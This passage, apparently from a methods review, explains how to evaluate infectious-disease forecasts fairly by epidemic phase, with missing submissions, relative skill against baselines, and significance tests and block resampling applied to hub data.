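It may therefore be fairer to compare the hospital's 60% coverage during growth with 75% than with 90%. If the forecasts were independent, a model with 75% coverage would have the count inside its interval in six or fewer of ten weeks about 22% of the time. The result would then be weak evidence about the model, though the hospital still had four weeks with counts outside the interval.

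### Defining phases without hindsight

Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by assigning each forecast to a phase using only what forecasters could have known when they issued it. Honest forecasts then have the best expected score within every phase, because they already take into account everything that determined the phase. In the example, all forecasts issued at 100 admissions are in the same group whatever happens next, so the honest forecaster has the better score, 83 against 400.

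A simple way to identify the phase is to compare the latest weekly count with the previous one. The evaluator might call a rise of more than 20% growth, a fall of more than 20% decline, and anything in between stable. Small counts often change by this much by chance, so small places need averages over more weeks.

Another common way to define these phases is by the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Infections grow when it is above 1 and decline when it is below 1. But evaluators have to estimate it. Patients also reach hospital some time after infection, so admissions can still be rising after the reproduction number has fallen below 1.

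Calendar periods are also safe if the evaluator fixes them before the season. Named waves are usually defined in hindsight, and they may differ in more than their growth. *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data* reports notably worse forecasts in the early pandemic and the Omicron wave than in the period between them. Reporting was also most unusual in those two periods, and the first had test shortages and long delays, so poor data may explain part of the difference.

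A forecast hub should not use the competing forecasts to select the weeks for comparison. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) considers an agency comparing two systems' forecasts of heavy rain, defined as at least 20 mm in an hour. Selecting the hours when heavy rain fell leads to the forecaster's dilemma. If the agency instead selects the hours for which either system forecast at least 20 mm, a system can change which hours are selected by changing its forecast. The latest reported count is a better basis for selecting weeks, because no team controls it.

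To check a single model's calibration, however, evaluators can group targets by the model's own forecasts, as Tichy recommends. Likewise, when they report coverage separately for low and high counts, they should classify each target by the predictive median or the last known count, not by the count that later occurred.

A rule that uses only the data available when a forecast was issued cannot isolate the peak. A forecast issued the week before a peak looks like any other forecast issued during growth, so the growth group includes forecasts that extend past the peak. This is appropriate for users, who face the same risk that a peak is near whenever they rely on a forecast while admissions are rising.

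Data revisions can change which phase a forecast is assigned to. Suppose a region had 100 admissions last week and first reports 90 for this week, then corrects the figure to 110. Under a rule that only distinguishes rises from falls, the forecast moves from decline to growth, based on information forecasters did not have. If changes of up to 20% either way count as stable, this revision has no effect, but a larger one could still change the phase. Evaluators should therefore define phases with archived data from the forecast date, even if they score the forecasts against the final counts.

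### Scores weighted towards high counts

Evaluators can also emphasise high counts while still judging every week by using the threshold-weighted CRPS, which leaves out the part of the score below a threshold r. For counts, it is the ranked probability score with the sum starting at r instead of 0. Weeks with low counts remain in the average, so false alarms still worsen the score. When Lerch and colleagues set the threshold at the top 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

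For forecasts in a hub's format, an evaluator can raise every quantile and observed count below the threshold to the threshold, then calculate the usual score. With a threshold of 120 admissions, the honest interval from 67 to 150 becomes 120 to 150 and scores 30 every week. The exaggerating forecaster still scores 10 in growth. In decline, the observed 67 becomes 120, which is 25 below the exaggerating forecaster's interval, so the score is 10 + 250 = 260. The honest forecaster's average of 30 is better than the exaggerating forecaster's 135. Raising values to the threshold keeps the score proper, as does taking logarithms before scoring.

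The threshold should reflect a real consequence. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), which describes software for such scores, gives a rainfall example that emphasises amounts that often lead to flooding. A hospital could use the number of admissions at which it has to postpone operations. Giving more weight to the upper quantiles instead is generally less useful, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), because it emphasises a part of the forecast distribution rather than particular outcomes. For example, even the 0.95 quantile in a quiet week may be only 10 admissions, too few for the hospital to postpone operations.

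Weighted scores do not always make it easier to tell which model is better. When Lerch and colleagues simulated tests comparing two forecasts, tests using the ordinary logarithmic score often identified the better forecast at least as reliably as those using weighted scores. They explain this partly by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If one forecast is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to all the observed outcomes, and discarding some of this information can only weaken the test.

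*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) found a clearer benefit from weighting in one of its simulations. As the threshold rose, weighted scores generally identified the better forecast more often, while unweighted scores hardly ever identified it. But scores that used only the outcomes above the threshold lost this ability when few such outcomes remained. A hub with one or two surges a season has the same problem.

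A high threshold also misses early growth. A rise from 10 to 40 admissions may be the first sign of a wave, but it doesn't affect a score with a threshold of 120 if the forecasts also stay below 120.

### Simulated outbreaks

A simulation can provide many more growth phases than a real epidemic. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2025) simulated infections between individual people to create 324 outbreaks, each 300 days long. They varied the severity and course of the disease and how much people moved around. Every 20 days, 14 models and six ensembles forecast the number of hospital patients 7 and 14 days ahead.

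Béchade and colleagues divided the forecasts into five phases by the reproduction number on the day of the forecast: below 0.5, 0.5 to 0.8, 0.8 to 1.2, 1.2 to 3, and 3 or more. They then ranked the models by WIS within each phase.

A vector autoregression, which predicts from past hospital numbers, infections and mobility, had the best average rank of the 14 models overall. For forecasts 14 days ahead, its average rank was 2.6 when the reproduction number was between 1.2 and 3, but 6.3 when it was between 0.5 and 0.8, where six other models did better. A mechanistic model that used mobility data was the best when the reproduction number was below 0.5, but seven models did better between 1.2 and 3. A hospital that chose its model by overall rank would have used the autoregression throughout, including in phases where better models were available.

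This design largely avoids the forecaster's dilemma because the phase depends on the day of the forecast, not on what followed. However, the models did not have the simulator's exact reproduction number, so a model that always predicted rapid growth would still have had an advantage in the highest class. In a real outbreak, evaluators would also have to estimate this number from late and incomplete reports, which the simulation did not include.

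Béchade and colleagues then built an ensemble that changes with the phase. It uses the five models with the best ranks in the current class and gives the higher-ranked ones more weight. On outbreaks they had not used to choose the weights, it had the best average rank by WIS in every class except 1.2 to 3, where a simple median ensemble was better. On Swedish COVID-19 data from 2020, its average WIS was 73.8, compared with 77.4 for the median ensemble. A 5% lower score in one epidemic is weak evidence that the extra complexity is worthwhile.

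### US case forecasts during surges

The largest evaluation by phase is *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024). Lopez, Cramer and colleagues analysed about 9.7 million forecasts, one to four weeks ahead, that 24 teams issued between July 2020 and December 2021.

A week's phase depended on the reproduction number in the week that a team was trying to predict. The week was increasing if that number had a 90% probability of being above 1, and decreasing if it had a 90% probability of being below 1. Weeks between an increasing and a decreasing phase were peaks, and weeks between a decreasing and an increasing phase were nadirs, or low points. Weeks between two increasing phases also counted as increasing. Evaluators can apply these rules only once they know the later weeks, so the forecaster's dilemma applies.

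In a regression that adjusted for the number of cases, most models had better WIS in peaks and nadirs than in increasing and decreasing phases. Coverage was highest in nadirs. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50%. For the last ensemble forecasts CDC published, in December 2021, the reported counts were outside the 95% intervals in most locations at every horizon. CDC then stopped publishing case forecasts.

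Teams generally predicted too few cases in increasing phases and too many in decreasing ones. Identifying the phases in hindsight would produce part of this pattern even if the forecasts were perfect. The low coverage is harder to explain this way. Only about 2.5% of counts should fall above a calibrated 95% interval, so these misses could push coverage below 50% only if the selected weeks made up less than 5% of the total, or fewer than four of the 73 weeks. The drops in coverage occurred in three separate waves, and most models were also overconfident over the whole period. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the counts at any geographic scale.

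The comparison between models is less reliable, because models that tend to predict growth have an advantage in increasing weeks. Two ensembles, the Hub's and LNQ-ens1, did better than the baseline in every phase, which a model cannot do just by always predicting growth. But LNQ-ens1's forecasts ended in June 2021, so they don't cover Delta or Omicron. Although the baseline predicted no change, it did better than most teams in increasing and decreasing phases because its intervals were wider.

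Lopez and colleagues also checked how often forecasts had the right direction. They counted a forecast as increasing if its whole 50% interval was above the last known count. Such forecasts were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks. This describes how models overshoot, but a user would learn more from the share of increasing forecasts that were followed by a rise in cases.

Removing the weeks with revised counts, 17% of the total, left the results by phase essentially unchanged, which suggests that revisions did not distort the scores much. The phase labels still depend on hindsight.

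Phases based on outcomes are still useful for describing when forecasts failed, but health departments should not use them to choose a model for the next surge.

### Recent influenza seasons

The 2024–25 US influenza season was a difficult test. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, it had two peaks several weeks apart, and weekly admissions exceeded 50,000, compared with fewer than 30,000 in each of the two previous seasons.

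Frutos and colleagues report that their best weighted ensemble had a national WIS of 2,272 that season, 20% lower than the 2,828 of CDC's ordinary ensemble. While admissions were rising in January and February, it predicted more admissions than CDC's ensemble and was closer to the observed counts. The forecaster's dilemma applies to this second finding, because selecting months of growth favors higher forecasts. The WIS for the whole season is better evidence, since it also includes the decline.

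Even so, the result does not show which ensemble to use next time. The same weighting method had a national WIS of 6,018 in 2022–23, more than twice the ordinary ensemble's 2,590. Frutos and colleagues suggest that weights based on only the last two weeks may suit volatile seasons, and that longer periods may suit stable ones. With only three seasons of data, this remains a guess, and forecasters would have to recognise a volatile season early to use it.

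*Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) assesses the UK Health Security Agency's forecasts of daily admissions up to 14 days ahead. The agency had paused its forecasts over Christmas, when influenza peaked, and had used some models for only part of the season. Kennedy and colleagues therefore reran every model for every week and scored every possible three-model ensemble separately for each forecast date.

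A model that tends to continue exponential trends was the least helpful around the influenza peak, while models with flat forecasts, or forecasts that return to an average, did well. Flat forecasts naturally look good when growth stops. Scoring by date involves no selection, but picking out the dates around the peak does, because in late December nobody could have been certain that growth was about to stop. These results are a reason to include a flat model in the ensemble all season rather than switch to one when the peak seems near.

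The agency also forecasts the trend itself, giving probabilities that admissions will fall by at least 20% over two weeks, rise by at least 20%, or change by less than 20%. Kennedy and colleagues evaluate these forecasts with a ranked probability score for the three ordered categories. It averages two squared errors, one for the probability of a decrease and one for the probability of a decrease or stable admissions. A forecast of 10% for a decrease, 20% for stable and 70% for an increase scores 0.05 if admissions increase, 0.25 if they are stable and 0.65 if they decrease. The score is proper and covers every forecast date, so a forecaster cannot improve it by always predicting growth.

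For influenza across England, the agency's ensemble had an average score of 0.161, compared with 0.271 for the individual models. The direction with the highest forecast probability was correct 63% of the time. The ensemble's 90% intervals usually contained more than 90% of the counts, but coverage dropped in mid-November, when admissions began to rise earlier than expected.

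## Missing forecasts, baselines and differences due to chance

Kennedy and colleagues could rerun the agency's own models for the weeks they had missed. A hub cannot do this with other teams' models, so it has to compare models that forecast different weeks and places. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), which combined computational models with human judgment, the average computational model missed 34% of the possible forecasts and the average human forecaster missed 71%.

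Raw averages can be very misleading when models forecast different targets. The scoringutils guide *Handling missing forecasts* compares four models from the European hub. One of them, UMass-MechBayes, forecast only deaths and had an average WIS of 53. The hub's ensemble averaged 8,993 because it also forecast cases, which are far more numerous. On the 119 death targets that all four models forecast, the ensemble averaged 41 and UMass-MechBayes 50.

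Coverage also depends on which targets are compared. The ensemble's 50% intervals contained 63% of all the counts it forecast, but 87% of the counts for the shared targets. UMass-MechBayes's 50% intervals contained 46% of the counts for the shared targets, so the two models' coverage differed far more on those targets than it did overall.

A model's average WIS depends on which weeks it forecasts as well as which targets. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* that the WIS tends to be lower when there are few infections, so a model that forecasts mainly in quiet weeks gets a better average. The UK's 2020 evaluation included a similar warning because its models covered different periods.

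### Relative skill

The usual remedy is to compare models in pairs, using only the targets that both models forecast. The table below shows each model's average score in an example where half of the targets are easy and half are hard.

| Model | Easy targets | Hard targets | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| X | 12 | no forecasts | 12 |
| Y | 8 | 80 | 44 |

X has by far the best raw average, but both other models did better on the targets that X forecast. The evaluator can correct for this in three steps.

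First, for each pair of models, divide one model's average score on the shared targets by the other's:

- X to baseline: 12/10 = 1.2
- Y to baseline: 44/55 = 0.8
- X to Y: 12/8 = 1.5

Second, take the geometric mean of each model's ratios to all the models, including its ratio to itself, which is 1. With three models, this is the cube root of the product:

- X: (1 × 1.2 × 1.5)^(1/3) = 1.216
- Y: (1 × 0.8 × 0.667)^(1/3) = 0.811
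- Baseline: (1 × 0.833 × 1.25)^(1/3) = 1.014

The third step is to divide each result by the baseline's. This gives 1.2 for X and 0.8 for Y, so X is 20% worse than the baseline and Y is 20% better. Omitting each model's ratio to itself would change these figures to 1.31 and 0.72.

If every model forecasts every target, scaled relative skill is the model's average score divided by the baseline's. When forecasts are missing, it also depends on the other models taking part. If Y had scored 120 on the hard targets instead of 80, X's relative skill would have been 1.36, even with the same forecasts from X and the baseline. Scaled relative skill is therefore not strictly comparable between evaluations with different participants, and the direct ratio to the baseline on shared targets is a useful check.

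Bosse and colleagues recommend relative skill over raw scores whenever forecasts are missing, and advise calculating it from the individual scores before averaging. An evaluator who averaged first would compare X's 12 with Y's 44 and get a ratio of 0.27 instead of 1.5. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2025) also provide an option in *scoringutils* to calculate relative skill separately for each place or type of target. No ratio can be calculated for two models that have no targets in common.

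### What relative skill assumes about the gaps

Using relative skill means assuming that a model's advantage or disadvantage would be similar on the targets it skipped to what it was on the ones it forecast. X is 20% worse than the baseline on easy targets, but its performance on hard ones is unknown. If it had scored 60 on them, its average would have been 36, better than Y's 44. If it had scored 200, its average would have been 106, almost twice the baseline's.

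The assumption is doubtful if teams stop submitting when their models do badly. Becker and colleagues found that death-forecasting models with worse recent scores were slightly more likely to drop out the following week. If those models would have kept performing poorly, dropping out made their relative skill look better than it should.

A team could also do this deliberately. If its model scores 20% better than the baseline when counts are falling and 30% worse when they are rising, forecasting only when they are falling gives it a relative skill of about 0.8. The score is proper for each forecast submitted, but a team can still choose which forecasts to submit.

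Requiring a minimum number of forecasts limits the problem. Becker and colleagues considered only models available for at least half of their 52 forecast dates. For test ensembles, they also required at least half of the dates to have forecasts from every member. A hub should announce such a rule in advance. A model can still meet a 50% threshold without submitting forecasts during any wave.

### Common targets and filled-in scores

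A simpler comparison keeps only the targets that every model has forecast. It needs no assumption about missing scores, but its result applies only to those targets, and it can discard most of the scores. In the scoringutils example, it removes 411 of 887 scores, including every score for cases, because one of the four models forecast only deaths.

Relaxing the rule may not help. If the evaluator keeps targets that at least three of the four models forecast, all 887 scores remain, and UMass-MechBayes again appears to lead with an average of 53.

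The alternative is to fill in the missing scores. In 2026 scoringutils added functions for both approaches. The table shows how the average WIS of the two models with missing forecasts changes with the method used to fill the gaps. For comparison, the ensemble scored 8,993 and the baseline 14,321.

| Treatment of missing scores | UMass-MechBayes | epiforecasts-EpiNow2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 53 | 10,827 |
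| Use the average score of the other models | 11,236 | 10,450 |
| Use the baseline's score | 14,268 | 10,453 |
| Use the worst score for that target | 15,390 | 10,453 |

UMass-MechBayes drops from first place to third or last, depending on the method used to fill the gaps. Over 99% of its average then comes from scores for cases, which it never forecast, so its new rank is almost no guide to how well it forecasts deaths. Separate rankings for cases and deaths would be more useful.

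EpiNow2 improves under every method, even when it receives the worst score for each missing target, because it had missed nine forecasts of deaths, and all the scores for deaths were tiny compared with those for cases. *modelimportance* (2026), which describes software for measuring how much each model contributes to an ensemble, gives a similar example with influenza forecasts. One model had missed a target in Massachusetts that most others predicted well, and assigning it the worst value for that target raised its average contribution. Another had missed a much harder target in Texas, and doing the same lowered its average contribution.

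Filling in a model's missing scores with the average score of the other models can make it look better than it is. In the example with X and Y, this would give X a score of 90 on the hard targets and an overall average of 51. X would then appear better than the baseline, although it did worse on every kind of target it forecast. Using the baseline's score instead would give X an average of 56, slightly worse than the baseline's 55.

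A hospital that relies on one team and receives no forecast may plan for the latest count, which is what a "no change" baseline predicts. Giving the missing forecast the baseline's score therefore measures the service the hospital received, including its reliability, whereas relative skill is meant to measure the model itself. The guide calls using the baseline's score a reasonable default when a suitable baseline exists, but notes that the choice of baseline needs more research.

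Filling in missing scores matters less when a model has few gaps. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) compares forecasts for 50 US states over 109 weeks and four horizons, or 21,800 possible forecasts per model. Karlen-pypm submitted 20,400 of them. Any reasonable method of filling in the missing scores would probably give it a similar average, unless the missing 6% were exceptionally hard to forecast.

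Evaluators should not fill in coverage or bias this way. The software takes the highest number as the "worst" score, which for coverage means the interval contained the count. In the example, this raises the coverage of UMass-MechBayes's 50% intervals from 46% to 60%, partly because it counts missing forecasts as successes.

### Adjusting for difficulty by regression

Regression estimates how difficult each target was and how well each model did after allowing for this. A simple version is

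log(score) = difficulty of the target + effect of the model

In the example, the difficulties are log(10) and log(100), and the baseline's effect is zero. The effects of X and Y are log(1.2) and log(0.8), so the regression gives the same values as relative skill, 1.2 and 0.8. Like relative skill, it assumes that each model's effect is the same for easy and hard targets. An evaluator can let the effect vary between, say, periods of growth and decline, but only if the model made forecasts in both.

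Regression is particularly useful for comparing groups of models. Sherratt, Grah and colleagues used it in *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* (2025) to examine whether accuracy depended on the type of model, such as mechanistic or statistical, and on whether the model forecast for one country or several. They analysed 181,851 predictions from 47 models, submitted to the European hub between March 2021 and March 2023.

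They modelled the WIS on the log scale using a generalised additive mixed model, a regression that can fit smooth curves as well as straight lines and can allow for variation between groups, such as countries. The regression adjusted for differences between countries over time, the epidemiological situation (including its trend), the forecast horizon, and variation among individual forecasting models.

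Before adjustment, some types of model appeared to perform better than others. After adjustment, there was little systematic difference, though there was weak evidence that models that forecast for a single country did better than those that forecast for several. A plausible explanation for the change is that some types had forecast harder targets than others, so the unadjusted averages partly reflected the difficulty of the targets.

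Sherratt, Grah and colleagues say the adjustment was probably incomplete, and much of the variation in performance remained unexplained. The large number of predictions also makes the results look more precise than they are, because a comparison of model types has a sample of at most 47 models, several of which may share methods or data.

### How good the baseline is

The meaning of relative skill depends on how good the baseline is. The European hub's baseline used the latest weekly count as its median forecast at every horizon. Becker and colleagues explain that its intervals came from past weekly changes in the same series.

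The evaluator can build such intervals by treating rises and falls of the same size as equally likely, which keeps the median at the latest count. If the latest count is 100 and half of the past weekly changes were no larger than 10, the 50% interval for next week runs from 90 to 110. If 90% of the changes were no larger than 40, the 90% interval runs from 60 to 140. For longer horizons, the evaluator can simulate successive weekly changes and add them up. If the changes are independent, the intervals for four weeks ahead are about twice as wide as those for one week.

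In a real epidemic, counts that rose one week often rise again the next. If admissions grow by 20 every week, the no-change forecast is 20 too low after one week but 80 too low after four, so doubling the interval's width by week four is not enough. The intervals can also be too narrow after a quiet summer of small changes, and too wide after a large wave. In all these situations the baseline scores badly, which makes every model compared with it look better.

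If two models have average scores of 40 and 50 and the baseline scores 100, their ratios are 0.40 and 0.50, so both seem much better than the baseline. A better baseline, such as one that continues the recent trend, might score 45. The ratios would then be 0.89 and 1.11, and a hospital would have no reason to use the second model because it scores worse than the baseline. The first model's score is 20% lower than the second's with either baseline, so a weak baseline exaggerates the value of both models but doesn't change their order.

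The baseline can change the order of the models, however, if the evaluator averages ratios from different places. Model A scores 50 in one state and 20 in another, while model B scores 60 and 15. Against a baseline that scores 100 and 20, the average ratios are 0.75 for A and 0.68 for B, so B ranks first. If the baseline scored 60 in the second state instead, the averages would be 0.42 for A and 0.43 for B, and A would rank first. A geometric mean of the ratios would avoid this, because changing the baseline multiplies both models' results by the same factor.

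An evaluator should therefore choose the baseline before seeing the scores and report the baseline's average score as well as the ratios. A second baseline, such as a continuation of the recent trend or the average for the season, helps show how much the conclusion depends on the first.

### Relative skill in the European hub

Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, evaluated a year of forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead. Teams joined and left during the year and chose which countries to forecast, so the researchers used relative WIS, scaled to the no-change baseline and calculated separately for each combination of model, country, horizon and type of count.

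The ensemble's median value was 0.71, and the middle half of its values lay between 0.61 and 0.88. The other models' median was 1.04, with the middle half between 0.82 and 1.36, so more than half of their values were worse than the baseline's. The ensemble did better than 83% of the other models' values for cases and 91% for deaths.

For cases, the ensemble's median value rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, where the ensemble was only slightly better than predicting no change. For deaths, it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. Sherratt and colleagues caution that these values depend on the baseline, and that the right baseline for an epidemic is not obvious.

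The evaluation included 29 of the 48 models with submitted forecasts. The article gives no minimum number of forecasts for inclusion, but it excludes forecasts made around the time of anomalous data, defined as counts later revised by more than 5%. Forecasts from five of the 29 models had fewer than the full 23 quantiles. The hub left these models out of its ensemble, and the percentages above also exclude them. If they are counted in the percentages, the ensemble did better than 80% of the values for cases and 88% for deaths.

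Without a minimum number of weeks, some values may depend on very few. For deaths in Finland two weeks ahead, six models averaged only four scored forecasts each (24 in total). For cases in Germany one week ahead, 15 models averaged about 39 each (592 in total). A summary that counts each value equally gives four weeks in Finland as much influence as 39 weeks in Germany.

### Testing the difference between two models

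Even when no forecasts are missing, one model may score better than another by chance. The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, takes the difference between two models' scores in each week and divides the average difference by its standard error. If the models are equally good, the result should be close to zero. Values above about 1.96 or below about −1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

For forecasts h weeks ahead, evaluated over T weeks, the squared standard error is approximately

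[v₀ + 2 × (v₁ + … + vₕ₋₁)] / T

Here v₀ is the variance of the weekly differences, v₁ is the covariance between differences one week apart, and so on. The covariances account for the overlap between forecasts issued in successive weeks.

For example, over 30 weeks, model A's WIS for forecasts two weeks ahead is on average 8 admissions lower than model B's, and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 20. If the weeks were independent, the standard error would be 20/√30 = 3.65 and the statistic −2.19, which is significant. If differences in neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is √2 times as large, or 5.16, and the statistic is −1.55, which is not significant.

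The formula stops at h − 1 because well-made forecasts should not repeat the same error after the team has seen it. But a model that misses a new variant may repeat similar errors for months, so the differences can remain correlated beyond h − 1. The test is also unreliable with few weeks of data, because the covariances are then hard to estimate.

A permutation test does not need a formula for the standard error. Swapping two models' names in any week reverses the sign of that week's difference. If the models are equally good and interchangeable, the resulting pattern is as likely as the observed one.

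If A's score minus B's is −12, −9, −7, −3 and +2 in five weeks, the total is −29. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose the signs, and four of them give a total at least as far from zero as −29, so the p-value is 4/32, or 12.5%. Even if A had scored better in all five weeks, the p-value would have been 2/32, or 6.25%, so five weeks are too few for this test to reach the 5% level.

The test assumes that the two models are interchangeable, which is a stronger assumption than equal average scores. If A usually scores slightly better than the other model but occasionally much worse, the two averages may be equal, but the models are not interchangeable and the p-value can be misleading.

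Comparing many pairs of models can also produce significant differences by chance. The 29 models in the European study form 406 pairs, so if all of them were equally good, about 20 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Sherratt and colleagues did not test the differences formally, because it is unclear how best to do so for many models. An evaluator can reduce the number of chance differences by choosing a few comparisons in advance, such as each model against the ensemble.

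### Why many regions in one wave are weak evidence

A hub's scores for different places and horizons in the same week can be correlated, so treating each one as a separate test can overstate the evidence that one model is better. If A beats B in 40 of 50 regions in one week, a calculation that treats the regions as independent gives a p-value of about 1 in 40,000. But A may have won in most regions for a single reason, such as a correct guess about a new variant. The four horizons add little evidence, because forecasts issued on the same day share the same guess.

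The permutation test should therefore swap the models' names for a whole week, across all places and horizons. With one week there are only two arrangements, so the test correctly finds no evidence that A is generally better.

The dependence that makes coverage uncertain also affects differences in scores. In the next example, the difference in score between two models in each region has two parts. One part is the same for all regions in a wave and varies between waves with a standard deviation of 10. The other varies independently between regions with a standard deviation of 20. The table shows the standard error of the average difference.

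| Forecasts evaluated | Actual standard error | Standard error if regions seem independent |
|---|---|---|
| One wave, 50 regions | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| One wave, 500 regions | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| Four waves, 50 regions in each | 5.2 | 1.5 |

An average lead of 8 after one wave in 50 regions looks like 2.8 standard errors if the regions are treated as independent, but it is only 0.8 when the wave they share is taken into account. Ten times as many regions would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because they would all share the same wave, whereas three more waves would halve it. With only one wave, an evaluator cannot estimate the error that regions share, because it shifts every region by the same amount.

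### Resampling blocks of weeks

The best general way to show the uncertainty is to resample whole weeks, or preferably blocks of consecutive weeks. The evaluator groups the scores by the week in which teams issued the forecasts, keeping all places and horizons together, then draws blocks at random, allowing repeats, until the new dataset is as long as the original. The evaluator recalculates relative skill using the shared targets in the new dataset, and repeats the procedure at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms an approximate interval for relative skill.

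A small example has 12 weeks in three blocks of four. These are the total scores of two models over 50 regions:

| Weeks | Model A | Model B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 300 | 500 | 0.60 |
| 5 to 8 | 220 | 200 | 1.10 |
| 9 to 12 | 110 | 100 | 1.10 |
| All | 630 | 800 | 0.79 |

A's score is 21% lower than B's overall, on 600 combinations of region and week. But if the evaluator draws three blocks at random with replacement, there is a (2/3)³ ≈ 30% chance of missing the first block, and A's score is then 10% worse than B's. The ratio of A's score to B's ranges from 0.60 to 1.10 across the possible draws. A's lead depends on the first block, which a reader can't see from the overall ratio or the number of targets.

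Blocks should be at least as long as the longest horizon, and longer if one model tends to stay ahead for months. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence over time but leave fewer to draw from, since a year contains 13 four-week blocks but only four 13-week blocks. With only a few blocks, the interval is rough. Resampling also cannot represent a kind of wave that did not occur during the evaluation, so an interval from one winter may be too narrow for the next.

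To show how stable a ranking is, the evaluator can also rank the models in each resampled dataset and report how often each one comes first. This matters because the winner among many models has usually been lucky. If 20 equally good models have independent errors of about 5% in their estimated scores, the top-ranked one will appear about 9% better than average.

Like the UK evaluation, Becker and colleagues' results suggest that models' recent rankings only weakly predict their future performance. At each forecast date, they selected the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks and combined them into an ensemble. In five European countries, these ensembles did not consistently beat the median of all available models. Over only four weeks, a model can easily rank among the best by chance.
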